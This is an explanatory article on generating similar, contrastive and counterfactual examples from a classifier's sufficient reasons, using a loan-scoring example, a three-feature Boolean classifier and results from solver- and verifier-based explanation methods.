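# Generating similar and contrastive examples from the rules a classifier has learned

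## Similar, contrastive and counterfactual examples: the basic ideas

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. Banks use classifiers to decide which loan applications to approve, and hospitals use them to pick out scans that need a second look. Most modern classifiers learn from past cases, so there is no list of rules to consult. Someone who wants to know why a particular loan application was refused learns little from reading thousands or millions of numerical weights.

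Examples offer another way to explain a prediction. Comparing the refused application with a second one that the classifier also refuses, or with a slightly different one that it approves, shows what mattered. Good examples are hard to find, but one source is the implications contained in the classifier, which are statements of the form "if these features have these values, the prediction is this class". Someone who knows the implications that hold around an input also knows which changes to it will leave the prediction the same and which might change it.

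A feature is one property of an input, such as income or the number of open loans, and each feature has a set of possible values. The feature space is the set of all combinations of these values. A classifier is a function κ that assigns exactly one class to every point in that space, and the instance is the point v whose prediction κ(v) needs an explanation. The space includes combinations that no applicant will ever submit, such as an age of four and an open mortgage, and an implication without exceptions has to hold for those as well.

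### Why this class and not that one

An applicant who asks why she was refused usually wants to know why she was refused instead of approved, not the full history of the decision. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research on how people explain things to each other, and the first of its four main findings is that people ask why P happened rather than Q. P is called the "fact" and Q, which did not happen, the "foil". What counts as a good answer depends on the foil. For example, "she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat is a reason to do either.

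A foil also makes the explainer's work easier. Miller gives the example of a program that labels pictures of arthropods. Six legs are enough to explain why the label is "beetle" rather than "spider", though not enough to make an animal a beetle. Without the foil, a complete answer would also have to cover eyes, wings and stingers. People tend to choose foils that resemble the fact. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) points out that people are more likely to ask "why crow rather than magpie?" than "why crow rather than emu?"

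Some philosophers doubt that every why-question implies a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, treat plain questions asked out of curiosity as a separate kind, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) mentions Ruben's view that older theories of explanation can handle contrast. For classifiers, the dispute matters little in practice. With two classes there is only one possible foil, but with ten someone has to decide whether "not this class" means any of the other nine or one in particular, which changes the examples. Logical work on classifiers addresses both plain and contrastive questions. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), one type of explanation answers "why?" and the contrastive type answers "why not?".

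Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced counterfactual examples for classifiers to the field in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They borrowed the idea of the "closest possible world" from philosophy and proposed telling people what small change would have reversed an automated decision about them. Miller's review, from the same year, presented evidence from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science that people explain by contrast.

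### One applicant, five kinds of example

Suppose a woman earns £30,000 a year, has one open loan, keeps no pets and asks a bank for £20,000. The bank's classifier, trained on past loans, happens to work as follows: one point for each £1,000 of income, minus ten points for each open loan, plus eight points for each pet, and approval from 35 points upwards. The points for pets are an accident of the training data. The amount she asks for has no effect at all. She has 20 points, and the bank refuses. (The incomes of £30,000 and £45,000 come from an example by Wachter and colleagues, the pets from one by Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. The scoring only serves to make the arithmetic easy to check.)

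| | Income | Amount | Open loans | Pets declared | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | £30,000 | £20,000 | 1 | 0 | 20 | refuse |
| Similar example | £31,000 | £20,000 | 1 | 0 | 21 | refuse |
| Contrastive example | £60,000 | £20,000 | 1 | 0 | 50 | approve |
| Counterfactual example | £45,000 | £20,000 | 1 | 0 | 35 | approve |
| Semifactual | £30,000 | £5,000 | 1 | 0 | 20 | refuse |
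| Adversarial example | £30,000 | £20,000 | 1 | 2 | 36 | approve |

A similar example is an input close to the instance that receives the same prediction. The applicant on £31,000 is also refused, which suggests that the woman's refusal was not a fluke. Researchers often use the nearest neighbours in the training data as similar examples. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) warn in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* that such searches do not always check that the prediction matches. A neighbour can fall just on the approval side of the boundary, and presenting it as a "similar case" will confuse people.

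A contrastive example has a different prediction from the instance being explained, and the differences between the two are meant to account for the different outcomes. The applicant on £60,000 differs from the woman only in income, so income alone can change the prediction. The comparison doesn't show how much more she would have needed to earn.

A counterfactual example is an input close to the instance that receives a different prediction. It shows what would have had to differ for the prediction to change. With an income of £45,000, for example, the woman would reach exactly 35 points. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) gives the usual definition, which selects the smallest change that leads to the other class. Freiesleben explains that an input farther away than necessary can include changes that have no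 effect on the prediction. If the bank showed the woman an applicant who earned £45,000 and asked for only £10,000, she might wrongly conclude that the smaller request had helped.

Usage of these terms varies. Poché and colleagues use "contrastive" as an umbrella term for counterfactuals, semifactuals and adversarial examples. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) found that "contrastive explanation", "counterfactual explanation" and "necessary reason" are used for essentially the same thing. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, however, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) start from nine formal properties and arrive at five types of counterfactual.

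A semifactual keeps the prediction the same despite a large change, and in English it usually starts with "even if". Even if the woman had asked for £5,000, the bank would have refused. A semifactual is farther from the instance than a similar example is. According to *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026), most methods look for the largest change to a single feature that leaves the outcome the same. Showing such a change is meant to convince people that the feature matters less than they thought, and there is some evidence that it works. An earlier survey, *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023), describes experiments by McCloy and Byrne about a man who has an allergic reaction to his dessert. "If only he had chosen differently" led people to see his choice as more of a cause, while "even if he had chosen differently" led them to see it as less of one. Artelt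 and colleagues note that semifactuals still lack a generally accepted formal definition.

An adversarial example is a nearby input that the classifier gets wrong. If the woman declares two pets that she does not own, she has 36 points and gets the loan, although she is no better able to repay it. This looks like a counterfactual, since it is a nearby input with the other class, and Wachter and colleagues described such a perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". Freiesleben disagrees, arguing that misclassification distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals. A classifier that is never wrong would still have counterfactuals, because some inputs get the other class and at least one of them is nearest, but it would have no adversarial examples.

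The argument is convincing, but its test requires knowing the right answer, and a bank seldom learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. Poché and colleagues instead distinguish the two by purpose, with counterfactuals used to explain and adversarial examples to test robustness. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, use "adversarial example" for any input within a set distance that gets another class, whether or not that class is correct. The overlap also has practical uses. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, save the unfinished points from a search for counterfactuals and train the classifier on them as adversarial examples.

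### How to measure "close"

The woman has more than one way to an approval. She could earn £45,000, or she could earn £35,000 and pay off her loan, which also comes to 35 points. Which of the two is closer to her present situation depends on the distance, and three distances are in common use:

- L0, or Hamming distance, is the number of features whose values differ.
- L1, or Manhattan distance, adds up the sizes of the differences: Σ|xᵢ − vᵢ|.
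- L2, or Euclidean distance, is the straight-line distance: the square root of Σ(xᵢ − vᵢ)².

By L0, the pay rise to £45,000 is closer than the combination, because it changes one feature instead of two. By L1 it is farther, at 15,000 against 5,001, and by L2 it is farther by almost the same margin. The problem with these raw figures is that an entire loan counts as much as one pound of income. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest dividing each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of its values from their median. If this is £15,000 for income and 1 for open loans, the pay rise measures 1 and the combination measures 1⅓, so the pay rise is closer again.

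L2 also favours spreading a change over several features more than L1 does. A change of 6 units in one feature gives a distance of 6 under both measures, while changes of 3 and 4 units in two features give 7 under L1 and 5 under L2. The single change is therefore closer under L1, but the two smaller changes are closer under L2. The main argument for L1 over L2 is that people find an example easier to follow when few features differ. L0 favours few changes most strongly because it counts only how many features differ. It ignores the size of each difference, so incomes of £45,000 and £60,000 are equally close to £30,000. For a feature whose values have no order, such as occupation, we can measure only whether two values are the same or different.

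The choice of distance measure can change the counterfactual considerably. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades and looked for counterfactuals with an average predicted score. With plain Euclidean distance, one student's counterfactual lowered the earlier grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 but barely changed the entrance exam score, from 39.0 to 38.4. When they scaled each feature by its standard deviation, the counterfactual for the same student and network lowered the grade average from 3.1 to 3.0 and the exam score from 39.0 to 34.0. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists several more distances and also finds that the choice significantly affects the results.

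### A classifier with eight inputs

For following the logic, a smaller classifier is more convenient. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use one with three yes/no features, x1, x2 and x3, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. It predicts class 1 if (x1 AND x2) OR x3 is true, and class 0 otherwise. The whole classifier fits into a table:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | Class |
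|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With yes/no features the three distances all rank inputs in the same order, so the question of scale disappears.

The instance (1, 0, 0) gets class 0. The table contains the implication that if x2 = 0 and x3 = 0, the class is 0. This implication is exact because both rows that meet the condition have class 0. It does not mention x1, so changing x1 gives a similar example, (0, 0, 0). An input that breaks the condition may get class 1. Switching x2 gives (1, 1, 0) and switching x3 gives (1, 0, 1), both in class 1 and one change away from the instance. The input (0, 1, 0) also breaks the condition but stays in class 0, because x1 = 0 and x3 = 0 are also enough for that class.

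The shorter implication that the class is 1 if x3 = 1 covers half of the table. For the instance (1, 0, 1), it gives three similar examples: (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Changing x3 to 0 in the instance gives (1, 0, 0) and changes the class. The same change to (1, 1, 1) gives (1, 1, 0), which stays in class 1 because x1 and x2 are both 1.

Some useful-looking statements are only approximate implications. For example, "If x1 = 1, the class is 1" holds in three of the four rows with x1 = 1 but fails for (1, 0, 0). For someone whose instance is (1, 0, 0), this statement is worse than no statement because it gives the wrong class.

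### Reasoning from conditions, or moving the input

There are two different ways to get from (1, 0, 0) to an example in class 1. One is to reason from conditions that guarantee a class. Together, x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 guarantee class 0, so any change of class must involve x2 or x3. Since x3 = 1 guarantees class 1, switching x3 works whatever the values of x1 and x2. This gives the counterfactual example (1, 0, 1) and also shows that all inputs with x3 = 1, four of the eight, are in class 1.

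The other way uses no conditions. It treats the classifier's output as a number, such as a score for class 1, and moves the input in small steps that raise the score, with a penalty for moving too far from the instance, until the class changes. Wachter and colleagues proposed a search of this kind. It requires an output that changes gradually, as a neural network's does, so it can't be used on the classifier in the table, whose output jumps straight from 0 to 1 and has no slope to follow. The search returns a single point and does not show what the classifier does with the inputs around it.

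Numerical search is nevertheless extremely popular, and Artelt and colleagues largely explain why. Such methods usually cannot guarantee that they find the closest example, but finding it is computationally hard for most types of classifier, with decision trees among the few exceptions. Reasoning from conditions is computationally hard too. A table of eight rows is quick to read, but a classifier with 50 yes/no features would need more than a thousand trillion rows, so its implications have to be found another way.

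## Conditions that fix a prediction, and the similar examples they give

Without a table to read, someone has to find a condition that the instance meets, prove that every instance meeting it gets the same prediction, and remove any parts that aren't needed to guarantee this. The result is called a sufficient reason, or abductive explanation (AXp).

Formally, a sufficient reason is a set of features α. If v is the instance and c is its class, α has to meet two requirements:

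- For every input x in the feature space, if xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in α, then κ(x) = c.
- No proper subset of α has this property. In other words, leaving out any feature would let in an input with another class.

The first requirement is that if an input x has the same values as v for these features, its class is c. This implication is exact because it must hold for every x in the feature space. The second requirement excludes unnecessary features. Without it, the set of all features would always qualify, since only v matches v on every feature, but that set would not explain the prediction.

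For the woman who applied for a loan, the sufficient reason for the refusal is her income and her lack of pets. With an income of £30,000 and no pets, she can reach at most 30 points, by having no open loans, and approval takes 35. She would therefore be refused whatever the number of loans and the amount, so paying off her loan would not have been enough on its own. Income and pets both have to stay in the set, because a high enough income or enough pets would get her the loan.

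### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a sufficient reason is a deletion algorithm. It starts with all features fixed at the instance's values and frees them one by one. Each time, a reasoner (a solver that can settle such questions for the whole feature space) checks whether any input that agrees with the instance on the remaining fixed features gets another class. If one does, the algorithm fixes the feature again; otherwise, the feature stays free.

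For (1, 0, 0), which is in class 0, the run looks like this:

| Feature to free | Still fixed | Can the class change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | No | x1 stays free |
| x2 | x3 = 0 | Yes, for example (1, 1, 0) | x2 is fixed again |
| x3 | x2 = 0 | Yes, for example (1, 0, 1) | x3 is fixed again |

This leaves {x2, x3}, the same condition that the eight-row table gave. One pass through the features is enough because if a set of features fails to fix the class, every subset of it fails too. A feature that had to stay fixed early in the run therefore cannot become unnecessary later.

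The instance (1, 1, 1), in class 1, has two sufficient reasons, and the order of the features determines which one the algorithm finds. If it starts with x1, it frees x1 and then x2, because x3 = 1 alone guarantees class 1. It has to keep x3, since with nothing fixed the input could be (0, 0, 0), so the result is {x3}. If it starts with x3, it can free x3, because x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 together also guarantee class 1. It then has to keep both x1 and x2, so the result is {x1, x2}. No feature can be removed from either set, but the second is twice as large as the first, so the deletion algorithm does not always find the reason with the fewest features.

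It needs one check per feature, which is slow for an image with a thousand pixels. Testing all features separately and then freeing every one that passed would be faster but unsound, as Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME*. For the instance (1, 1, 1), freeing x1 alone is safe and so is freeing x3 alone, but freeing both allows the input (0, 1, 0), which is in class 0.

### How the reasoner sees the model

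Before a reasoner can work with a trained model, someone has to translate the model into constraints. The question then becomes whether any input satisfies all of them. Solvers for such problems are exact given enough time, and Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, reports that modern SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of true/false variables.

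Tree ensembles translate fairly naturally. Each tree compares features with thresholds ("is income below £35,000?") until the input reaches a leaf, which has a score. The classifier adds up the scores from all the trees and predicts the class with the highest total. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, give an example with three small trees that predict whether someone earns at least $50,000. For a married man who works in sales, the leaves contribute 0.1063, 0.0707 and −0.0128. The total is positive, so the prediction is "yes". If his occupation changes to "service", the second tree's contribution drops to −0.2231 and the total becomes negative, so occupation has to stay in the sufficient reason.

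To find such inputs automatically, Ignatiev and colleagues use MaxSAT. A MaxSAT solver finds an assignment that satisfies every hard clause and maximizes the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses. The thresholds in the trees divide each numerical feature into finitely many intervals. The hard clauses describe these intervals and the paths through the trees, and the leaf scores become the weights of the soft clauses. To test whether a set of features is sufficient, the solver fixes them at the instance's values and searches for the input on which another class scores highest relative to the original one. If the classifier still assigns that input to the original class, the set is sufficient.

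The ensembles had 50 trees per class, and the largest translation had 10,183 variables and 102,611 clauses. Finding one sufficient reason took 1.5 seconds on average (median 0.27 seconds) over 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets. The reasons contained nine features on average, while the datasets had between 7 and 60 features.

Neural networks need a different translation. A ReLU neuron, the most common kind, computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This choice is the neuron's only nonlinear step, and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) can express it with one binary variable per neuron. The encoding sets z = y − s, where y is the neuron's output and neither y nor s can be negative. The binary variable forces one of the two to be zero. If z = 3, then y = 3 and s = 0, and if z = −2, then y = 0 and s = 2. Without the binary variable, the solver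 could also satisfy z = 3 with y = 5 and s = 2, giving the neuron an output of 5 instead of 3.

Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, which gives 24 binary variables and about 17 million ways to set them. The solver can discard most of these combinations without trying each one, but every additional neuron doubles their number. The sufficient reasons for these networks were long, with a mean of almost 20 features and a median of 15.

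### The largest networks so far

In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva put the limit for exact sufficient reasons at a few tens of ReLU neurons, and the networks that Ignatiev and colleagues explained in 2026 are still that size. Researchers have reached much larger networks by computing distance-restricted sufficient reasons, which are easier to find. Huang and Marques-Silva define these as reasons that only have to fix the class for inputs within a distance ε of the instance.

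The restriction can make a reason much shorter. In their example, a classifier predicts class 1 if x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and the instance is (1, 1, 1). Over the whole feature space, the sufficient reason needs all three features, since a large enough value of x₂ or x₃ would change the class. If the total change can be at most 1, fixing x₁ is enough, because x₂ + x₃ can be at most 3, which is below 4x₁ = 4. The implication is still exact, but it holds only in the neighbourhood of the instance.

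The restriction also allows the use of verifiers, programs built to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a network's prediction. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the verifier α,β-CROWN computes bounds on the network's outputs and, where the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. It uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) notes that such tools now handle models with millions of parameters, though transformers remain difficult.

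*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how bounds work with a toy network that gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. When the first feature varies between 0 and 1 and the other two stay fixed, class 1 scores between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55. These ranges do not overlap, so the network still predicts class 2 and the first feature does not need to be fixed.

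To save time, the method runs most checks on a smaller network, made by merging neurons that behave alike. Merging widens the ranges. In the toy example they become 12 to 28 and 31 to 59, which do not overlap, so the check still proves that the prediction is fixed. If only the third feature is held fixed, the ranges in the merged network overlap, even though class 2 still wins in the original network. An overlap therefore does not prove that the prediction can change, so the method splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check. Every set it returns is sufficient for the original network. If the verifier can decide every check on the full network, the set is also proven to contain no pixel that could be removed while keeping it sufficient.

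Their largest network classifies photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images, and has more than four million weights in one layer. An explanation took about 20 minutes on average, compared with 31 minutes without merging. The guarantee covers only changes of up to 0.001 per pixel (the radius), because the network was not very robust. On handwritten digits with 784 pixels, increasing the radius from 0.007 to 0.012 raised the average size of a reason from 59 pixels to 219. Anchors, a much faster method that tests its rules on random samples, found sets that were actually sufficient for 25% of the digits and 3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

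Boumazouza and colleagues went further by accepting approximate reasons, which always fix the class within the radius but may include unnecessary pixels. Their method can free many pixels at once. It uses the verifier's bounds to calculate the most that each pixel could contribute towards each rival class. A group of pixels can vary together if their total contribution towards each rival does not exceed the original class's lead over that rival. Suppose the lead is 10 over one rival and 20 over another, and three pixels could contribute 2, 7 and 3 towards the first rival and 8, 4 and 3 towards the second. All three cannot be freed together, because their contributions towards the first rival total 12, but any two can.

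They applied this to ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with residual blocks, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. The main step took about 32 minutes per image and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels. For the full procedure, the paper gives an average of 241 freed pixels. The reasons therefore contained about half to three-quarters of the image, which is too much for a concise explanation. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports results on the largest networks, which have hundreds of thousands of neurons. It uses a definition that takes less computation, "verifier-optimal robust explanations", and networks that their developers had trained to be provably robust, which makes them easier to verify.

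### From sufficient reasons to similar examples

Once we have a sufficient reason, generating similar examples takes little extra work. We keep the features in the reason at the instance's values and change the others as we like. Every input we get this way has the same class, so we don't need to run the classifier on it. We get the closest examples by slightly changing just one of the other features.

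For (1, 1, 1), the reason {x3} gives three similar examples, (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), while the reason {x1, x2} gives only (1, 1, 0). The two sets have no example in common. Someone who sees only one set will think that the features that vary in it do not matter, which are x1 and x2 in the first set and x3 in the second. Showing examples from both is safer. If there is time for only one reason, choosing the order in which the deletion algorithm tries the features can help, because it is most likely to free the ones it tries first. For example, a bank that wants to show applicants that the amount makes no difference should have the algorithm try the amount first.

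The reason for the loan applicant's refusal consists of her income and her lack of pets, so one similar example is a woman on £30,000 without pets who has no open loans and asks for £5,000. She has 30 points, and the bank refuses her too. The reason does not cover the applicant on £31,000, the similar example in the first table, because it includes income, which has to stay at exactly £30,000. Sufficient reasons exclude many inputs of the same class in this way. Those for tree ensembles are somewhat less strict, because a feature can move between two neighbouring thresholds without changing the path through any tree.

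Distance-restricted reasons have a more serious limitation. For ResNet-2B, the free pixels could change by at most 2/255, or two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. An image changed this little looks the same as the original to a person, who would learn little from it as a similar example, though the result may be useful for studying robustness.

Nearest neighbours from the training data avoid this problem because they are real cases, and Poché and colleagues cite user studies in which people generally found such cases more convincing than other explanations. But "near" is hard to define. Distance between raw inputs reflects the data and not the model, so some researchers compare activations in the network's last hidden layer, and others give more weight to the features that matter most for the prediction. Even then, people may not see why two cases count as similar. If both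 show something red and round, a person may think the colour matters when the model responds to the shape. The nearest neighbour can also be far away where data are sparse.

A sufficient reason solves the first of these problems because it specifies exactly which features the examples must share. It can also filter the training data. Any training case that matches the instance on every feature in the reason is real and certain to get the same prediction. Longer reasons match fewer cases, though, and a reason with 20 features may well match none.

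Poché and colleagues define a semifactual as the point farthest from the instance among those with the same prediction. Taken literally, this definition allows a point that is far away in an irrelevant direction. They therefore propose that a semifactual should also lie close to the decision boundary and in the direction of the nearest case from the other class.

KLEOR, by Cummins and Bridge, looks for a same-class case between the instance and its nearest neighbour from the other class. Nugent and colleagues change the instance slightly many times to estimate where the nearby boundary lies, then choose the same-class case closest to that boundary. An earlier method by Doyle and colleagues scores cases by how useful their feature differences are as an explanation. Most methods since 2020 generate new points instead of selecting existing cases.

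Sufficient reasons supply some semifactuals directly, such as "even if you had asked for £5,000 and paid off your loan, we would have refused", which changes two free features at once. They do not supply "even if you had earned £44,000", although it is true (34 points) and shows the applicant how close she would have been. To find it, a method has to change a feature that belongs to the reason and stop just before the boundary. A sufficient reason does, however, cover every combination of its free features. Cummins and Bridge warned that the line from a semifactual to a counterfactual can cross the boundary several times, so the two points do not show which inputs between them keep the class.

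### Features that cannot vary independently

So far, free features could take any combination of values. Suppose that in the three-feature classifier, x2 = 1 means that a patient is pregnant and x3 = 1 means that the patient's sex at birth was female. Then (1, 1, 0), which the reason {x1, x2} gave as a similar example for (1, 1, 1), describes a pregnant patient who was male at birth. The classifier puts that input in class 1, so the implication is correct, but the example is useless because no such patient exists.

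Impossible inputs also make reasons longer than necessary. For (1, 0, 0), the deletion algorithm had to keep x2 fixed only because of the same impossible patient, (1, 1, 0). Adding the constraint that x2 = 1 requires x3 = 1 rules out this counterexample, so x3 = 0 is enough to fix class 0. Being male at birth already implies not being pregnant, so the reason doesn't need to include x2 = 0.

If φ stands for the constraints, a set α now only has to guarantee that κ(x) = c for every x that agrees with v on α and satisfies φ. We pass φ to the reasoner as additional constraints. We can also use φ when generating similar examples, to discard any combination of values that violates it.

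Yu and colleagues prove that constraints never force a reason to become longer. If a set of features fixes the class for all inputs, it also fixes the class for the inputs that satisfy φ. Running the deletion algorithm again on that set can only remove features. Constraints can, however, force contrastive explanations to become longer, because they can rule out the inputs that showed how the class might change.

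Some constraints are obvious in advance, but writing them all down for a large dataset would be tedious, so Yu and colleagues mine them from the training data. They delete the class column, choose one value of one feature, such as "married", and treat it as the class to predict. A MaxSAT solver then lists the shortest rules that predict this value without error on the training data, for example "if relationship = husband, then status = married". They repeat this for the other values and features, skipping rules that are logically equivalent to earlier ones.

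The tests of the method used 24 public datasets. Dividing numerical features into four, five or six intervals gave 62 versions of these datasets. Three types of model were trained on each version: decision lists (ordered if-then rules where the first match decides), boosted trees, and binarised neural networks, whose weights take only two values. With at most five conditions and values per rule, the miner found an average of 1,964 rules per dataset and finished within 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 versions. The rules were more than 99% accurate on average on data held back from the mining.

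For each test instance, they then computed up to 20 of the smallest sufficient reasons with and without the rules. The table shows how the rules changed the average size of the smallest reason on four datasets.

| Dataset | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| compas (reoffending) | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
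| lending (loans) | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| recidivism (reoffending) | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

The reasons became shorter in every case, often by about half and in extreme cases from 17 features to 2. The smallest contrastive explanations grew, for example from 1.00 to 1.60 features for decision lists on the adult dataset. The additional constraints did not slow the search for sufficient reasons much, if at all. The average time fell from 196 to 152 milliseconds for binarised networks and rose from 80 to 82 for boosted trees.

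Sampling methods such as Anchors also look more reliable when the rules are taken into account. Only 24% of the explanations that Anchors gave for decision lists were sufficient without the rules, but 74% were sufficient with them, because the rules exclude many of the counterexamples as impossible inputs. The test with the rules is much fairer if the rules are true.

The weak point is that a mined rule with no exceptions in the data can still have exceptions in the world. In a sample of six people that the paper uses as an illustration, the only man who does not live with family is separated, so the sample supports the rule that all such men are separated. Errors this crude become rare with thousands of records, but a rule that is 99% accurate still fails for some people. The shorter reason may be wrong for those people, who are likely to have unusual combinations of features and may have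 particular cause to ask for an explanation. As a partial remedy, Yu and colleagues offer a second deletion algorithm, which removes mined rules one at a time and keeps only those that a given reason depends on, so that a person can check them.

Constraints can also make some sufficient reasons redundant. With the pregnancy constraint, (1, 1, 1) has the sufficient reasons {x2} and {x3}, but {x2} works only because pregnancy implies that x3 = 1, so it adds nothing to {x3}. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) traces such redundancies to dependencies between features, which earlier work on constraints had ignored. Its solution is to consider which inputs each reason covers. Here, {x3} covers all four inputs with x3 = 1, and {x2} covers only two of them, so {x3} is the better explanation.

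The paper defines three new types of explanation on this basis. It also proposes versions that check a sample of inputs instead of the whole feature space, which greatly reduces the computation needed in the worst case. A reason found by sampling has no exceptions within the sample but may have some outside it.

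## Contrastive examples: breaking every condition that supports the prediction

Keeping all the features in a sufficient reason unchanged preserves the prediction, but changing one of them doesn't always change it. For example, the classifier with three yes/no features predicts class 1 if (x1 AND x2) OR x3 is true. The instance (1, 1, 1) is in class 1, and {x3} and {x1, x2} are both sufficient reasons for this prediction. Setting x3 to 0 breaks the first reason, but the class stays the same because the second still holds.

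A prediction often has several sufficient reasons and cannot change while any of them holds, so a contrastive example has to break them all. For example, "if x3 = 1, the class is 1" does not imply "if x3 = 0, the class is 0", because another sufficient reason for class 1 may still hold when x3 = 0.

Some of these reasons are easy to overlook, even in a model that people can read. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) give an example in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* with five features that each take the value 0, 1 or 2. The first rule predicts "no" if x1 and x2 are both 1. If it does not apply, the second rule predicts "yes" if x3 is anything other than 1. Otherwise, the prediction is "no". When every feature is 1, the first rule applies, so a reader would probably name x1 and x2 as the reason for the "no". But x3 = 1 is also a sufficient reason, because it blocks the only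 rule that predicts "yes", so the prediction stays "no" if only x1 changes.

### Which features have to change

A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a set of features β. If v is the instance and c is its class, β has to meet two requirements:

- At least one input x agrees with v on every feature outside β and has κ(x) ≠ c.
- No proper subset of β has this property.

The input x in the first requirement is the witness. The input (1, 1, 1) has two contrastive explanations, {x1, x3} with the witness (0, 1, 0) and {x2, x3} with the witness (1, 0, 0). The set {x3} fails the first requirement, as the opening example showed. The set {x1, x2, x3} meets the first requirement but not the second.

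A sufficient reason applies to every input that shares certain values with the instance, whereas a contrastive explanation needs only one input with another class. A contrastive explanation therefore shows that some change to its features would change the prediction, not that every change would. For the woman whose loan application the bank refused, {income} is a contrastive explanation because an income of £45,000 would get her the loan. An income of £31,000 would not, so the explanation would be of little use to her without the witness, which gives an income that is high enough.

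The witness always differs from the instance on every feature in the contrastive explanation. If the two agreed on one of these features, changing the others would be enough to change the class, so the explanation would not be minimal. Changing additional features can restore the original class. For (1, 0, 0), switching x2 changes the class, but switching x1 as well changes it back.

When a classifier has more than two classes, people often want to know how to reach a particular one. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* distinguishes basic contrastive explanations, where any other class will do, from targeted ones. To find a targeted one, the algorithm lets every feature vary and requires the prediction to be the desired class. It then tries fixing each feature in turn at the instance's value, and keeps it fixed only if some input can still reach that class. The features it could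 not fix are the ones that have to change.

A verifier can test whether a set of a neural network's input features is contrastive by fixing all other features at the instance's values and searching for an input with another class. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extends this test to networks that control a robot over several steps. In its toy example, the network has three yes/no inputs, and the third must have the same value in the first and second steps. A contrastive explanation for the two steps includes the third input at both, because changing its value at only one step would describe a situation the robot could never be in.

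### How contrastive explanations follow from sufficient reasons

The sets {x1, x3} and {x2, x3} follow from the two sufficient reasons for (1, 1, 1), which are {x3} and {x1, x2}. A set must contain x3 to break the first reason and x1 or x2 to break the second. Only these two sets do both without including unnecessary features.

The same method works for every classifier and every instance. Suppose we let a set of features S vary and keep the others fixed. Either the fixed features guarantee the class, or some input with the same fixed values gets another class. So S is contrastive exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) defines the duality this way.

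Letting the features in a set S vary while the others stay fixed can change the class exactly when S shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason. If S shares no feature with some sufficient reason, that whole reason stays fixed, so the class cannot change. Conversely, if varying S cannot change the class, the fixed features are sufficient, and we can remove unnecessary ones until we have a sufficient reason that shares no feature with S. A set that shares a feature with every sufficient reason is a hitting set of those reasons. The contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets, which stop being hitting sets if we remove any feature.

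Conversely, the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. If we fix a set of features that contains no feature from some contrastive explanation, all the features in that explanation are free to vary, so the class can change. For (1, 1, 1), the minimal sets that hit both {x1, x3} and {x2, x3} are {x3} and {x1, x2}, which are the two sufficient reasons.

| Instance | Class | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations | Witnesses |
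|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | {x3}, {x1, x2} | {x1, x3}, {x2, x3} | (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | {x2, x3} | {x2}, {x3} | (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) |
| The loan applicant | refuse | {income, pets} | {income}, {pets} | Income of £45,000, two pets |

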